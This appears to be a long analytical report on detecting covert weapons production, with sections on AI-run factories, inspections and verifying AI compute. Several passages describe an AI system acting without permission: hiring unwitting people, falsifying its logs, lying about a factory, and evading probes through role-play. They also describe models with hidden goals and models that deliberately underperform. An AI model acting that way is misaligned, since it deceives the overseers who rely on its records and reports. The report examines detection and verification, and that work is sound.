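Israeli agents abducted Vanunu before the newspaper published his story, and he spent 18 years in prison. Few people will take such a risk without protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-run project to build advanced AI have protected channels for warnings, a formal way to dissent and stronger safeguards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues propose using whistleblowers and interviews to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, which may need little equipment.

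Rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar reward for reporting hidden arms production could work well against a company, whose employees can go to the police. Members of a faction would need to report to someone outside it who is authorized to hear secrets, such as a legislative committee. A state that builds in secret will treat its own whistleblowers as traitors, so only another country can offer them safety.

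An AI system acting without permission might hire people who don't know they work for an AI. A public hotline could help uncover this if it told people what to look for, such as an employer nobody has met who sends machine parts to a rented garage. Rewards for tips would also attract false reports from people who wanted the money or had a grudge against a competitor.

### Are human sources becoming more valuable?

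In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan is a researcher at the RAND Corporation and a former CIA officer. The paper appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are his own.

He expects AI to make satellite images and other technical intelligence so cheap that every government has them. Any advantage would then have to come from sources rivals can't easily get, such as a well-placed agent. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models made a few gamblers rich until all serious gamblers had them. The argument is persuasive for competition between intelligence services, but it matters less for finding a factory, because a government whose satellites can spot a missile plant is no worse off if other governments can spot it too.

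Mulligan's argument about disinformation is more relevant. Suppose a government uses AI to fake ten phone calls for every real one that might interest a spy. Eavesdroppers who couldn't tell them apart would mostly collect false information. An agent might be able to identify the real calls without knowing what was said, and the eavesdroppers could then learn that from the recordings. A covert builder could fake orders and delivery schedules in the same way.

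He also argues that technical methods will still be unable to obtain some information, including leaders' intentions and files on computers with no network connection. If faked voices and broken encryption make electronic messages untrustworthy, agents can still use old methods such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves a package for another to collect later.

AI surveillance would make human agents harder to run, as Mulligan acknowledges. Security services could use software to search weeks of camera footage for an intelligence officer passing a hiding place and a stranger stopping there days later. They would still struggle to tell a dead drop inside a paper cup from ordinary litter. But they could inspect every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer, so hiding officers' identities will matter more. These tools protect a state's programme better than a company's or a faction's,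 since the state controls most of the cameras.

Agents may also use AI to invent secrets. Someone with a plausible job title could keep producing believable reports and forge photographs to support them. Mulligan cites a system that used people's faces to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, but he expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. If 5 of 100 strangers who offered information were honest, a test with 98% accuracy would pass all five and about two liars. At 80% accuracy, it would pass four honest people and 19 liars. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) is sceptical that AI has improved on the polygraph.

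Mulligan assumes that people will still have access to the secrets that matter, and he accepts that human intelligence will be less valuable overall if fewer people have that access. His case is therefore weakest for a factory where only the AI has the plan. A human agent there might report that the night shift had begun, but probably not what it was for. Recruiting someone close to the leadership would be more useful but much harder.

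To improve the odds, he suggests giving case officers, who recruit and handle agents, basic training in AI, because an officer who doesn't recognise a valuable remark won't report it. He also wants them to understand that some people who work on AI are uneasy about its dangers and might respond to appeals to that concern more than to patriotism or money.

### Records an AI-run industry would create

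Somebody has to tell an AI system that runs a factory what to make, so the system's logs, if it keeps any, could show the factory's purpose more directly than a satellite image. They could also include the designs, orders, camera images and machine commands that the system produces. The builder might disguise the instructions, for instance by asking for a drone that carries a "1 kg payload", but references to fuzes or blast tests might appear in other entries.

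If the builder rents its AI, the provider has records of the account, payments and usage, and perhaps the text of its exchanges with the AI. Police can demand these records from a provider in their own country, but a foreign intelligence service would have to break into the provider's systems or intercept the traffic. A builder that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids the provider.

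Remote control is harder to hide than occasional messages. If people or a central AI system steer 50 robots by video, at 5 megabits per second for each stream, the factory sends about 2.7 terabytes a day. Encryption hides the pictures but not the volume, the timing or the address at the other end. A security-camera company might send as much, so heavy traffic justifies only further investigation. Running the AI inside the factory would remove most of this traffic.

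Coordination may leave a pattern even when every message is encrypted. Suppose a motor delivery is late, and within a minute 12 supposedly unrelated firms change their orders. If this happened repeatedly, investigators would have good reason to suspect that one system was managing all 12. The builder could hide the pattern by adding random delays, but then the firms would respond more slowly to problems.

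A builder's AI could also falsify the logs. A hash chain is a partial remedy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate all the later hashes, and an outsider who holds a recent hash would notice the change. But the chain would not reveal entries that were false when they were written, such as drones logged as scooters, so investigators would still need to compare the log with deliveries and power use.

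### Can an AI system be a witness?

Investigators who seized the AI system could copy it, ask it the same question in many ways and restart it whenever they liked. But a trained model's information about a particular factory usually comes only from the notes and files it can read, so a copy without them might contain nothing about the factory. Matching answers from several copies would also not be independent evidence, because the copies share the same training and may have read the same false records.

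*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines a lie detector as a method for judging whether a statement is a lie for the model in question, which is different from judging whether it is false. If the builder has told the AI that the drones will deliver medicine, the AI can repeat this without lying, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the statement.

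The main candidates are probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. Researchers often measure them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on one kind of falsehood also detected politically motivated ones, scoring at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They also identified hidden goals in all but one of the specially trained test models. The exception, a model trained to underperform at mathematics, scored 0.63. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts, which is closer to keeping a real secret than telling a lie on researchers' instructions.

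Other results are much worse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites early probes that scored between 0.96 and 0.999, and a later experiment in which the average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after the models had further training. A score below 0.5 means the probes tended to rate lies as more honest than the truth. The paper's own tests suggest the information was still in the model and the probes were misreading it. Probes fitted to both honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000 where those fitted only to obedient behaviour scored close to zero. Investigators could order a seized system to lie about facts they can check and fit a probe to the results, but they wouldn't know whether those lies resembled its lies about the factory.

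*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that probes often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. A false account of a hidden factory would often be a lie of that sort. An AI system that runs a front company is also constantly playing a character, and role-play causes problems for probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found this when it tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts.

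A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a false-alarm rate of 2% for each innocent step, it caught 56.8% of the jobs that involved falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also add up across a factory job, which may have many steps. If investigators flagged any job with at least one suspicious step, and the errors were independent, they would flag 64% of honest 50-step jobs at the 2% rate.

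An AI system's testimony is useful for deciding where to look. If it identifies a warehouse, investigators can go there and count any warheads. On present evidence, they should give its denials very little weight.

### Hopes for private audits and lie detection

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful about what these technologies might become. Its *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, published along with this list of further research. The group includes privacy-preserving audits and lie detectors among the possible "AI Silver Bullet" technologies for dealing with covert AI projects, but says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. A drone workshop, however, may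 need hardly any.

In a privacy-preserving audit, an AI auditor would examine secret records on a computer that both sides trusted, and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a factory had made weapons. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this appeals to states because they fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and to companies because they fear losing trade secrets.

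The trusted computer doesn't exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, connected to monitoring hardware in the data centres under inspection. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes how rival states might add such monitoring to existing equipment, but calls the design a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Both proposals concern AI computing. An audit of factory records would also need a way to confirm that the records matched what the factory made, and it could not cover an undeclared workshop.

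Lie detectors that worked on people could be more powerful, since officials know things that factory logs don't contain. The AI Futures Project thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks if developers work openly, so that no single government or company controls the technology. A government that controlled it alone could question its weapons staff every month and remove anyone considering talking to a foreign spy.

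## Inspections agreed between rivals

Rival governments can agree to inspect each other. Unlike spying and eavesdropping, these inspections have the builder's consent, and inspectors have a legal right to enter a building and ask what it is for. Each government accepts foreign inspectors at home because it wants inspectors in the other's factories.

Under most of these agreements, governments declare their relevant sites and stocks, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. Cameras, seals or resident inspectors monitor the most important sites between visits. A government that thinks a rival has left something out may be able to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site at short notice.

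### Declarations and routine visits

Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that inspectors learn little if they can check only what a state declares. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare, for example, their uranium mines and any factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can normally visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material.

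The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. In these states it can try to establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), the agency reached that conclusion in 2024 for 75 of 137 states and was still working on it for another 61. Most of the 61 probably have no undeclared material, but showing that something doesn't exist takes years, even when it is as rare in ordinary industry as uranium enrichment.

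Chemical weapons inspectors have a much larger civilian industry to cover. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces a treaty in effect since 1997. According to the American Chemical Society, they carried out more than 5,500 inspections up to June 2014 and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. If only one site had been breaking the rules and they had chosen sites at random, they would have had about a 40% chance of visiting it in those 17 years.

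Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the programme was thought to be gone by 2016, but investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The government fell in December 2024, and its successor gave inspectors wider access. The OPCW had "no doubt" that the old authorities had continually tried to mislead it about the programme's extent (OPCW 2025). By March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 locations, and OPCW (2026) reported that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of them. The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but its inspectors got wide access only after a defeat, much as in Iraq.

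### Monitoring the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included continuous monitoring of a weapons factory. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. One of these, the Soviet SS-20, came from a plant at Votkinsk that also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and monitored its gate day and night, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans could examine any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and look inside up to eight missile canisters a year. They had no right to enter the assembly halls, so the Soviet Union could keep its production methods secret.

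Inspectors also had to tell the missiles apart at military bases. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the SS-20 and SS-25 shared a first stage, but detectors could distinguish them by their neutron emissions because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The reading showed which missile was in the canister without revealing much about the warhead's design.

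Gate monitoring works best for large products. An SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, so inspectors could ignore cars. But a car boot might hold 20 boxed drones of 20 litres each, so 100 staff cars could carry away 2,000 drones in one evening, which is the monthly output of the drone plant in earlier examples. A highly automated plant would have fewer cars, but inspectors would still have to open every van.

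Drones and robots also have no equivalent of the neutron reading. Help Net Security points out that an AI model's code gives no outward sign of what the model will do. Two robots that look identical could run different software, with one packing medicine and the other packing explosives.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article gives the broadest right to inspect suspect sites. Any member can request an inspection of any place under another member's control. The accused government cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if at least three-quarters of its members (31) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

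The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. If the host objects to the accuser's boundary around the site, it can propose a wider one and must bring the inspectors to that boundary within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can then negotiate the boundary for up to 72 hours. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, so a host given the minimum notice has about five days in total.

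While they wait, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site and sample air and soil just outside the boundary. Inside, they work under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of the buildings instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not being used to break the agreement.

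Five days is plenty of time to move drones, though it is short for removing chemical residue. A month's output of 2,000 drones would fill half a large lorry. The host doesn't have to start recording the vehicles that leave until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, so the lorry would have a full day to leave. Private cars are exempt from inspection throughout. Inspectors who found idle robots and logged-off computers could learn little about what the plant had made the week before. An agreement on robot factories would need to get inspectors to the gate within hours and require the host to preserve the robots' records from the moment of notice.

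### Which powers governments have used

No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never asked for one. In 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

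Governments have good reasons to hesitate to request an inspection. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and might help a guilty government that had moved the evidence in time. The OPCW notes that negotiators had a different political environment in mind, and that members have preferred to send special missions to places such as Syria and Ukraine. The unused power to demand inspections may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. It would also be slow to use in some countries, because 51 of the 193 members had not said by May 2025 where inspectors should enter.

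Governments use milder powers more often. On 5 March 2026, five European governments asked Russia for clarification under the same article. It allows ten days for an answer, though a government can meet that deadline without giving a useful one. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that Russia replied on 13 March and that France sent another note in May.

The IAEA used its wider access to visit three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and it found man-made uranium particles at each one, according to its director general. Iran delayed two of the visits for months, but the particles were still there. The IAEA also has an older and stronger power to demand a special inspection. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

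Inspections can also break down when rivals most need them. The IAEA (2026) told its board in March that after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran still allowed visits to undamaged facilities but otherwise withheld the reports and access its agreement required. Another report by the IAEA (2026) quotes Iran's position that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

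### How many sites inspectors must visit

Suppose a country declares 1,000 factories and k of them secretly make weapons. Inspectors visit n factories at random and always recognise a violation when they see one. Their chance of finding at least one is approximately

chance = 1 − (1 − n/1,000)^k

The expression in brackets is the chance that inspectors do not visit a particular violating factory. They find nothing only if they visit none of the k violating factories.

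| Factories in violation | Chance with 100 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | About 259 |
| 50 | 99.5% | About 58 |

Splitting one large plant into ten makes each site harder for satellites and neighbours to notice, but it also raises the chance that inspectors visit at least one site from 10% to 65%. This is a strong argument for using random inspections against a dispersed industry.

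The argument depends on inspectors recognising what they see. If they recognise only one violating workshop in five, 100 visits have about an 18% chance of exposing at least one of the ten. Splitting a plant into 50 workshops still makes discovery more likely if inspectors recognise more than about one workshop in 50. Below that rate, splitting the plant helps the builder. A large missile plant would be hard to mistake, but inspectors might well recognise fewer than one in 50 rooms where robots assemble drones without warheads.

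Random visits to declared factories also can't find a workshop that nobody declared. If ten hidden plants were among a million buildings, as in an earlier example, inspectors would need about 259,000 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need leads from satellites, sales records or informants. Two rounds of screening in that example cut the million buildings to 108, including eight of the hidden plants. Twenty random visits to those buildings would give inspectors a better than 80% chance of finding at least one plant, assuming they recognised it.

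### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

During the INF negotiations, the United States demanded the right to inspect any suspect site at any time. In 1987 the Soviet Union showed that it was willing to agree. American agencies and defence companies then had to consider having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States withdrew the demand.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of difficulty explains why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, each state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on together. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s, when American intelligence used United Nations inspections as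 cover for eavesdropping on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

This trade-off can prevent a deal, as in the sampling example. Suppose a rival wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten violating factories, which takes 259 visits, but the host's generals believe that letting foreigners map more than 150 factories would make the country too easy to attack. With 150 visits the chance is about 80%, so the governments can agree only if the rival accepts that figure or the generals accept more risk.

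Declaring the sites of a dispersed arms industry is dangerous even before any inspection, because it shows a rival where to strike. Ukraine's drone workshops have survived partly because Russia often doesn't know where they are. Governments at war won't exchange lists of such sites, and governments that expect a war may not either.

### Daley's warnings

In August 2026, Daley applied three warnings from arms control to AI, including Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. His test case is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. Inspectors would want to know how many chips each data centre had and how it used them. That information could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did secret work.

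Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying more effective. Satellites and remote sensors let inspectors monitor a site without visiting it, but a rival could also use software that detects forbidden training runs to infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. The host must consider what a rival might learn by applying future software to data it hands over today.

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he also warns that politicians decide how much checking is enough. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban could point out that an explosion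 in a large cavity would be harder to detect, and supporters could reply, also correctly, that digging the cavity would be difficult and risky.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. This is plausible, but the INF Treaty shows that governments can escape the cycle when they want an agreement badly enough. The Soviet Union had refused intrusive inspections for decades before it accepted American inspectors at Votkinsk.

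To slow the cycle, Daley proposes what he calls filterability. Inspectors would receive only the data that shows compliance, and the host could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. The two sides would test beforehand how much else a rival could infer from repeated requests or by combining the data with other sources. He also wants them to jointly test possible ways to cheat, so that arguments about loopholes are based on evidence. Similar work for the later ban on all nuclear tests took scientists two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

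Daley says we can only conjecture whether filtering can work for AI computing against a hostile state. Filtering has worked in simpler cases. Inspectors used the neutron reading to answer one question about a missile, and the yes-or-no chemical test is used to answer one about a sample. An inspector in a robot factory would have to find out what the robots could make next month, and it's hard to see how any answer could avoid revealing the factory's commercial secrets.

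### Proposals for inspecting AI computing

AI researchers have adapted these older procedures to computing, with AI chips in place of nuclear material. Their proposals differ mainly in the smallest use of computing they would cover.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts with locating AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Future chips might prove their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than about 1,000 km from the server. This check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it to answer from somewhere else.

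Operators would also keep a record of every job, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Another suggestion is to limit how much data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't join a larger training run efficiently. The proposal's main weakness is that training could be spread over many modest sites, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

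*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six kinds of evidence, each meant to be sufficient by itself. Three come from hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The hardware still needs a lot of research before it can resist a determined state, but governments could start interviewing people now. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for months and deliberately excludes smaller ones.

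The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is optimistic about verifying rules on data centres, even though it assumes developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. It is much less hopeful about rules on AI in weapons, rating their verifiability as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

The strictest proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Owners could keep no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. At half its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about 15 days to reach the approval threshold and four years to reach the ban.

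Somebody could link thousands of these small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting each unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. In its simulations, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, so MIRI considers it highly unlikely to stay secret. The simulations extrapolate from smaller experiments, and MIRI had not published the full study when it announced the result.

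| Proposal | What it would monitor | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Where AI chips are, and whether known chips are training large models | Training spread over many sites that are too small to monitor |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Work that uses thousands of chips for months | Smaller projects |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI work in data centres of many sizes | Most details of AI in weapons and other mobile devices |
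| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, large training runs and some research | Factories that run existing AI on small clusters |

MIRI's argument about numbers is much weaker for a drone industry. If each site had a 0.1% chance of discovery in a year, at least one site in a network of 20,000 would almost certainly be found that year, but the chance of finding any of the 64 drone plants in the earlier example would be only about 6%.

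### Could limits on computing replace limits on arms factories?

Limits on computing would help if Binder is right that robots lack only a competent controller. A ban on large training runs could then postpone the self-expanding industry, and inspectors would need to monitor only data centres, not every factory.

But a controller for robots may not need a large training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of data it learns from). A model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²² calculations, about 2% of the level the MIRI draft would ban. Its developer would need approval, but could present it as a controller for warehouse robots. Better training methods would also let a model of the same size do more.

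Running a trained model is harder still to limit. Suppose each of the 64 plants has 50 robots, and each robot needs a tenth of an H100-equivalent. A plant would need only five H100-equivalents, well below the limit of 16. The draft counts separate clusters as one if they work on a task together, but inspectors would first have to find the connection. If each robot needed a whole H100-equivalent, every plant would exceed the limit. Whether the plants would exceed it therefore depends heavily on how much computing a factory robot needs, which is still unknown.

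Limits on AI training would not affect a steady military buildup that relies on human workers and existing AI. On present evidence, such limits might slow the growth of automated arms production, but they can't replace limits on weapons, explosives and factories.

### A declaration regime for robot factories

There appears to be no published proposal for such a regime, so the following sketch is inferred from the nuclear, chemical and missile agreements. The table lists what governments would have to declare.

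| Declaration | How inspectors could check it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at each site, by serial number | Count them and compare the total with makers' sales | Robots made at hidden sites |
| The site's greatest output if it never stopped | Examine the machines and power supply | Later gains from better software |
| Products it could switch to, and how fast | Ask for a demonstration | Designs and programs kept elsewhere |
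| Military explosives and fuzes, including old stocks | Weigh stocks and monitor factory gates | Undeclared plants |
| Records of what the robots made | Compare them with deliveries and power use | False entries that match other false records |

The rivals would first have to decide which factories to include. The world has about 5 million industrial robots, and if the average site had 50, there would be 100,000 sites. To have a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten violators, inspectors would need to make 10,000 random visits. At the OPCW's average pace up to 2014, that would take about 30 years. Exempting sites with fewer than 500 robots would shorten the list, but it would exempt every workshop in the drone examples.

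Inspectors would do better to concentrate on explosives. Suppose a plant makes 5,000 tonnes of military explosive a year, and the error in its annual balance has a standard deviation of 25 tonnes. If inspectors limited false alarms to 5%, they would have about a 99% chance of noticing that 100 tonnes were missing, enough for 100,000 drones with 1 kg warheads. A state could avoid this check only by building a secret explosives plant or using undeclared stocks.

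The rules could also make violations easier to recognise. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 required visible differences between bombers that carried cruise missiles and similar bombers that did not. A robot agreement could ban explosives and fuzes from any site that assembles drones. If an inspector found the explosive RDX at such a site, that would be a violation, whatever the drones were supposedly for. A builder could still store warheads elsewhere until the last moment, but inspectors could look for those stores too.

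Each government could protect its list of addresses by handing over only a hash of each site's entry, then revealing the entry if inspectors selected that site. Inspectors could use the hash to check that the entry had not been changed, and the rival would learn the locations of only the sites it visited. A government could still leave a workshop off the list, so inspectors would also need the right to challenge any building and ask to see its entry on the list.

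An inspection agreement between rivals would bind their governments, but a government could sign in good faith while a company, a faction or an AI system acting without permission built weapons on its territory. The government might then welcome a foreign inspection that exposed the weapons, unless the faction controlled the ministry that received the inspectors.

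## Weighing incomplete and possibly faked evidence

Searches, informants and inspections usually produce clues rather than proof. For example, a firm might buy more motors than it needs for the scooters it claims to make and use as much power at midnight as at noon, while an inspector who visits sees nothing wrong. Analysts have to combine such clues into one estimate of how likely the firm is to be hiding an arms plant. Writing down how they calculated the estimate makes mistakes easier to find.

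### Multiplying the odds

The calculation uses odds instead of probabilities. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because 5 cases in 100 are real and 95 are not. Each clue changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if the programme exists than if it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the scooter firm, analysts might make these estimates.

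| Clue | Chance if the firm hides a plant | Chance if it is honest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four motors bought for every battery | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Steady power use day and night | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A visit that finds nothing wrong | 45% | 90% | 0.5 |

The three ratios multiply to 6, so the odds rise from 1/19 to 6/19 and the probability from 5% to about 24%. The firm is still probably honest. Multiplying is correct only if the clues are independent within each group, honest and guilty, meaning that a firm that shows one clue is no more likely than the rest of its group to show another.

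The result depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. The same three clues would take an analyst from 1% to about 6%, or from 20% to 60%. If the firm were picked at random from the earlier example's million buildings, ten of which are hidden plants, the clues would raise its probability only to 0.006%. Analysts also have to avoid counting a clue twice. If they noticed the firm because of its motor purchases, and set the prior at 5% for that reason, they can't also multiply the odds by 4 for the motors.

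### What silence is worth

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if a programme exists and a 5% chance if none does. The chance of no alarm is then 20% if a programme exists and 95% if none does, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. If the prior probability of a programme is 5%, no alarm lowers it to about 1%. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16 and would raise the same 5% to about 46%.

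Finding nothing is much less informative when the search is weak. If a search would detect only 10% of real programmes, finding nothing lowers the probability of a secret programme from 5% to 4.7%. A failed search therefore means little unless the searchers can estimate how often they would have found a real programme. One way to do this is to have a friendly team set up mock plants and see how many the searchers find.

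Two independent searches that find nothing would lower a 5% probability of a secret military buildup to about 0.2%. If the second search has the same blind spots as the first, the probability would stay at about 1%, where the first search left it.

### Sources that share an origin

Suppose one former employee supplied both the scooter firm's purchase records and its meter readings. If he forged one set, he probably forged the other, so the second set adds little evidence. In the extreme case, analysts should leave out its ratio of 3. The remaining ratios multiply to 2, which lowers the probability from 24% to about 10%.

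It is often hard to tell that several reports share one origin. An informant may tell the same story to two intelligence services, each of which passes it to a third as its own reporting. If a newspaper prints the story, an analyst may treat the article as confirmation. Counting reports is therefore a poor way to measure the strength of a case. Analysts need to trace each report back to the person or instrument that first produced it.

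### A builder who knows the methods

A builder who knows about a search can prepare for it, so the search may work less well than it did in tests. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 20% against a prepared builder, a search that found nothing would lower a 5% probability of a secret buildup only to about 4%.

A builder who learns that investigators compare purchases of motors and batteries can also remove that clue cheaply, by buying spare batteries and throwing them away. The purchases would then look normal, and analysts could wrongly take this as a sign of innocence. Similar preparation could work against spies. Mulligan suggests that counterintelligence services could adapt crime-prediction software to predict where foreign case officers will operate. A service that knew where to look could find the officers' agents and give them false information.

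However well a builder hides, a search that finds nothing is not strong evidence of a secret programme. If the builder in the example above were certain to evade the search, the probability of finding nothing would be 100% with a programme and 95% without one. That ratio of 1.05 would raise the probability of a programme only from 5% to 5.2%, so the result would be nearly worthless as evidence.

### Planted evidence

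How much a strong clue should count depends on how sure investigators are that nobody faked it. Suppose they obtain an order for 10,000 drone warheads with the scooter firm's name on it. They estimate a 10% chance of finding such a document if the firm is guilty and a 0.1% chance if it is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 100. The document alone would raise the probability of guilt from 5% to 84%.

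Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody would plant a document like this, whether or not the firm was guilty. The chance of finding one becomes about 14.5% for a guilty firm and 5.1% for an innocent one. The ratio falls from 100 to less than 3, and the probability of guilt falls from 84% to 13%. A document that looked more authentic would not help much, because forgers can make theirs look more authentic too. Analysts would learn more by finding out how the document reached them and who could have forged it.

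Exiles may fake evidence because they want a foreign government to overthrow the regime at home, and a competitor may do so because it wants the police to raid the suspected firm. A guilty builder might even plant false evidence against itself, expecting investigators to soon expose it and then distrust the next report. AI makes all of these deceptions easier because it can produce consistent false records.

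### The 2002 judgement on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

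The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that American defence intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports from him. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American officials had barely met him. American agencies also used another source on the laboratories after defence intelligence had warned that this source was a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

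Evidence for the nuclear programme included Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for rockets. Iraq already used tubes of the same size in rockets, so it might well have ordered more even without a nuclear programme. The likelihood ratio was therefore much closer to 1 than the CIA supposed. In March 2003, the IAEA announced that another piece of evidence, a set of documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, was forged.

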